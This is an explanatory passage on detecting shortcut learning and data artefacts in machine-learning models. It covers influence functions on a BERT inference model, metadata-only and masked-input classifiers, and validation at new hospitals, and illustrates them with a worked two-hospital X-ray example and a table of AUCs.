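A heat map covers one input and doesn't show where the network learned to respond to it. Influence functions partly fill this gap by estimating how a prediction would change if a given training example had less weight. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied them to a BERT model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. When they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model, its confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6% on average. Removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

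In one test, the model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most supported this judgement included a pair of identical sentences and several pairs that shared most of their words. The model may therefore have relied on shared words instead of grammar, which would lead it to judge wrongly that the first sentence also implies "The manager encouraged the secretary". A heat map over single words could hardly show this reliance, because it depends on the overlap between the two sentences.

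The most influential images for an X-ray model might all come from one clinic. That would be a good reason to investigate the clinic, but it would not show that there is an artefact, because the clinic might have the clearest images of the disease. Investigators would still have to find out how the clinic selected its patients and produced its images.

### Predicting the label without the relevant evidence

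The data question can also be tested without the original model, for example by training a new classifier only on metadata such as the hospital, date, machine type, file size or position in a recording session. In the two-hospital example, the name of the hospital predicts illness with an AUC of 0.90. In the confounded photographs of cats and dogs, the watermark alone would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80.

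If a model given only the metadata predicts the labels well on held-out cases, this shows that a shortcut was available, but not that any particular model used it. It also does not prove that the predictive variable is only an artefact. Technicians bring portable X-ray machines to the sickest patients, so the type of machine is related to how ill the patient is. A low score rules out only shortcuts based on recorded variables, and the metadata for an X-ray may include the name of the machine but not a change in its software halfway through the study.

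A model can score higher than the metadata alone and still depend on an artefact. The model that combined the hospital's mark with the shadow on the lung had an AUC of 0.97, well above the 0.90 available from the hospital's name, but it depended on the mark. A better check is to compare patients who share the same metadata, though the groups soon become small and the comparison has the same limitation as the within-hospital AUC.

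A second test removes the part of the input that should matter. Researchers could black out the lungs in every X-ray, train a new model on these images and test it on held-out images masked the same way. For pairs of sentences, they could delete the first sentence and see whether a new model can still predict if the deleted sentence implies the remaining one. Gihawi and colleagues did something similar with the cancer data. They kept only entries with no microbial reads and found that the normalised values still identified the cancers.

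If the new model succeeds, the rest of the input contains information about the label. That information may be legitimate, since lung disease can enlarge the heart. It can also come from the removal itself. Blacking out each patient's lungs along their outline leaves their size and shape visible, so it is safer to cover the same rectangle in every image. Failure is harder to interpret, because a machine's contrast setting also affects the lungs, and covering them hides part of its effect. The test also requires researchers to know which part of the input is relevant, and they may not know this when looking for a new sign of disease.

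A different test addresses the mechanism question by removing the suspected cue from a trained model's input. This approach worked on the horse Clever Hans. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he could not answer when he could not see a human face, which showed that he relied on seeing one. If he had still answered correctly, he might have been using another cue, such as the questioner's voice.

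### Validation at new sites

Testing a model at new sites combines the two questions, because the result depends on both what the model uses and how the new data differ from the old. The table shows AUCs from this test and the two tests that don't use the original model, with a column for each of the three models in the two-hospital example. In the first two rows, each AUC is for a new classifier, so it is the same in all three columns.

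| Test | Mark only | Shadow only | Mark and shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting illness from the hospital's name | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predicting illness with the lungs blacked out | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One new hospital with one machine | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two new hospitals with the same machines and the same imbalance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Two new hospitals with the same machines, half of the patients ill at each | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

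The first two tests reveal the problem in the data but cannot identify which model uses it. Testing at a single new hospital, like the within-hospital AUC, exposes the model that uses only the mark but not the mixed model. Testing at two new hospitals that share the original imbalance is misleading because the mixed model gets the best score. The hospitals could share that imbalance if both bought the same two machines and sent most of their ill patients to one of them. The crossed design, in the last row, distinguishes all three models.

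The watermark experiment shows the same pattern with real images. The AUC of the networks trained on confounded images fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on images without watermarks, and to 0.79 on images where watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Testing at a new site where the artefact is absent can therefore understate a model's dependence on it. In a similar experiment by Clark and colleagues, with whole-image brightness as the confound, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on unaltered images and to 0.64 on balanced ones.

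Accuracy can also fall at a new hospital when the model has not learned a shortcut. Patients there may have milder disease, or the machine may show real shadows less clearly. The networks trained without watermarks could not have learned a watermark shortcut, yet their AUC dropped slightly when watermarks appeared. Researchers can sometimes separate these explanations by training a model on images from the new site. If that model does well, the images there contain usable information, and the original model had learned something that did not carry over.

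A model's success at a new site is convincing only to the extent that the site collects its data differently. The race models' success at several American hospitals was less convincing for this reason. The new cosmological simulations had a different random arrangement of matter but came from the same kind of software, so testing on them could not reveal an error that the software makes every time. When researchers control the recording, they can break the link between artefact and label themselves, as Li and colleagues did by shuffling the photographs in the EEG experiment. With existing hospital images, they have to find a place where that link is already absent. One hospital that uses the same machine and position for every patient could be more informative than ten that X-ray their sickest patients in bed, even if the ten supply far more images.
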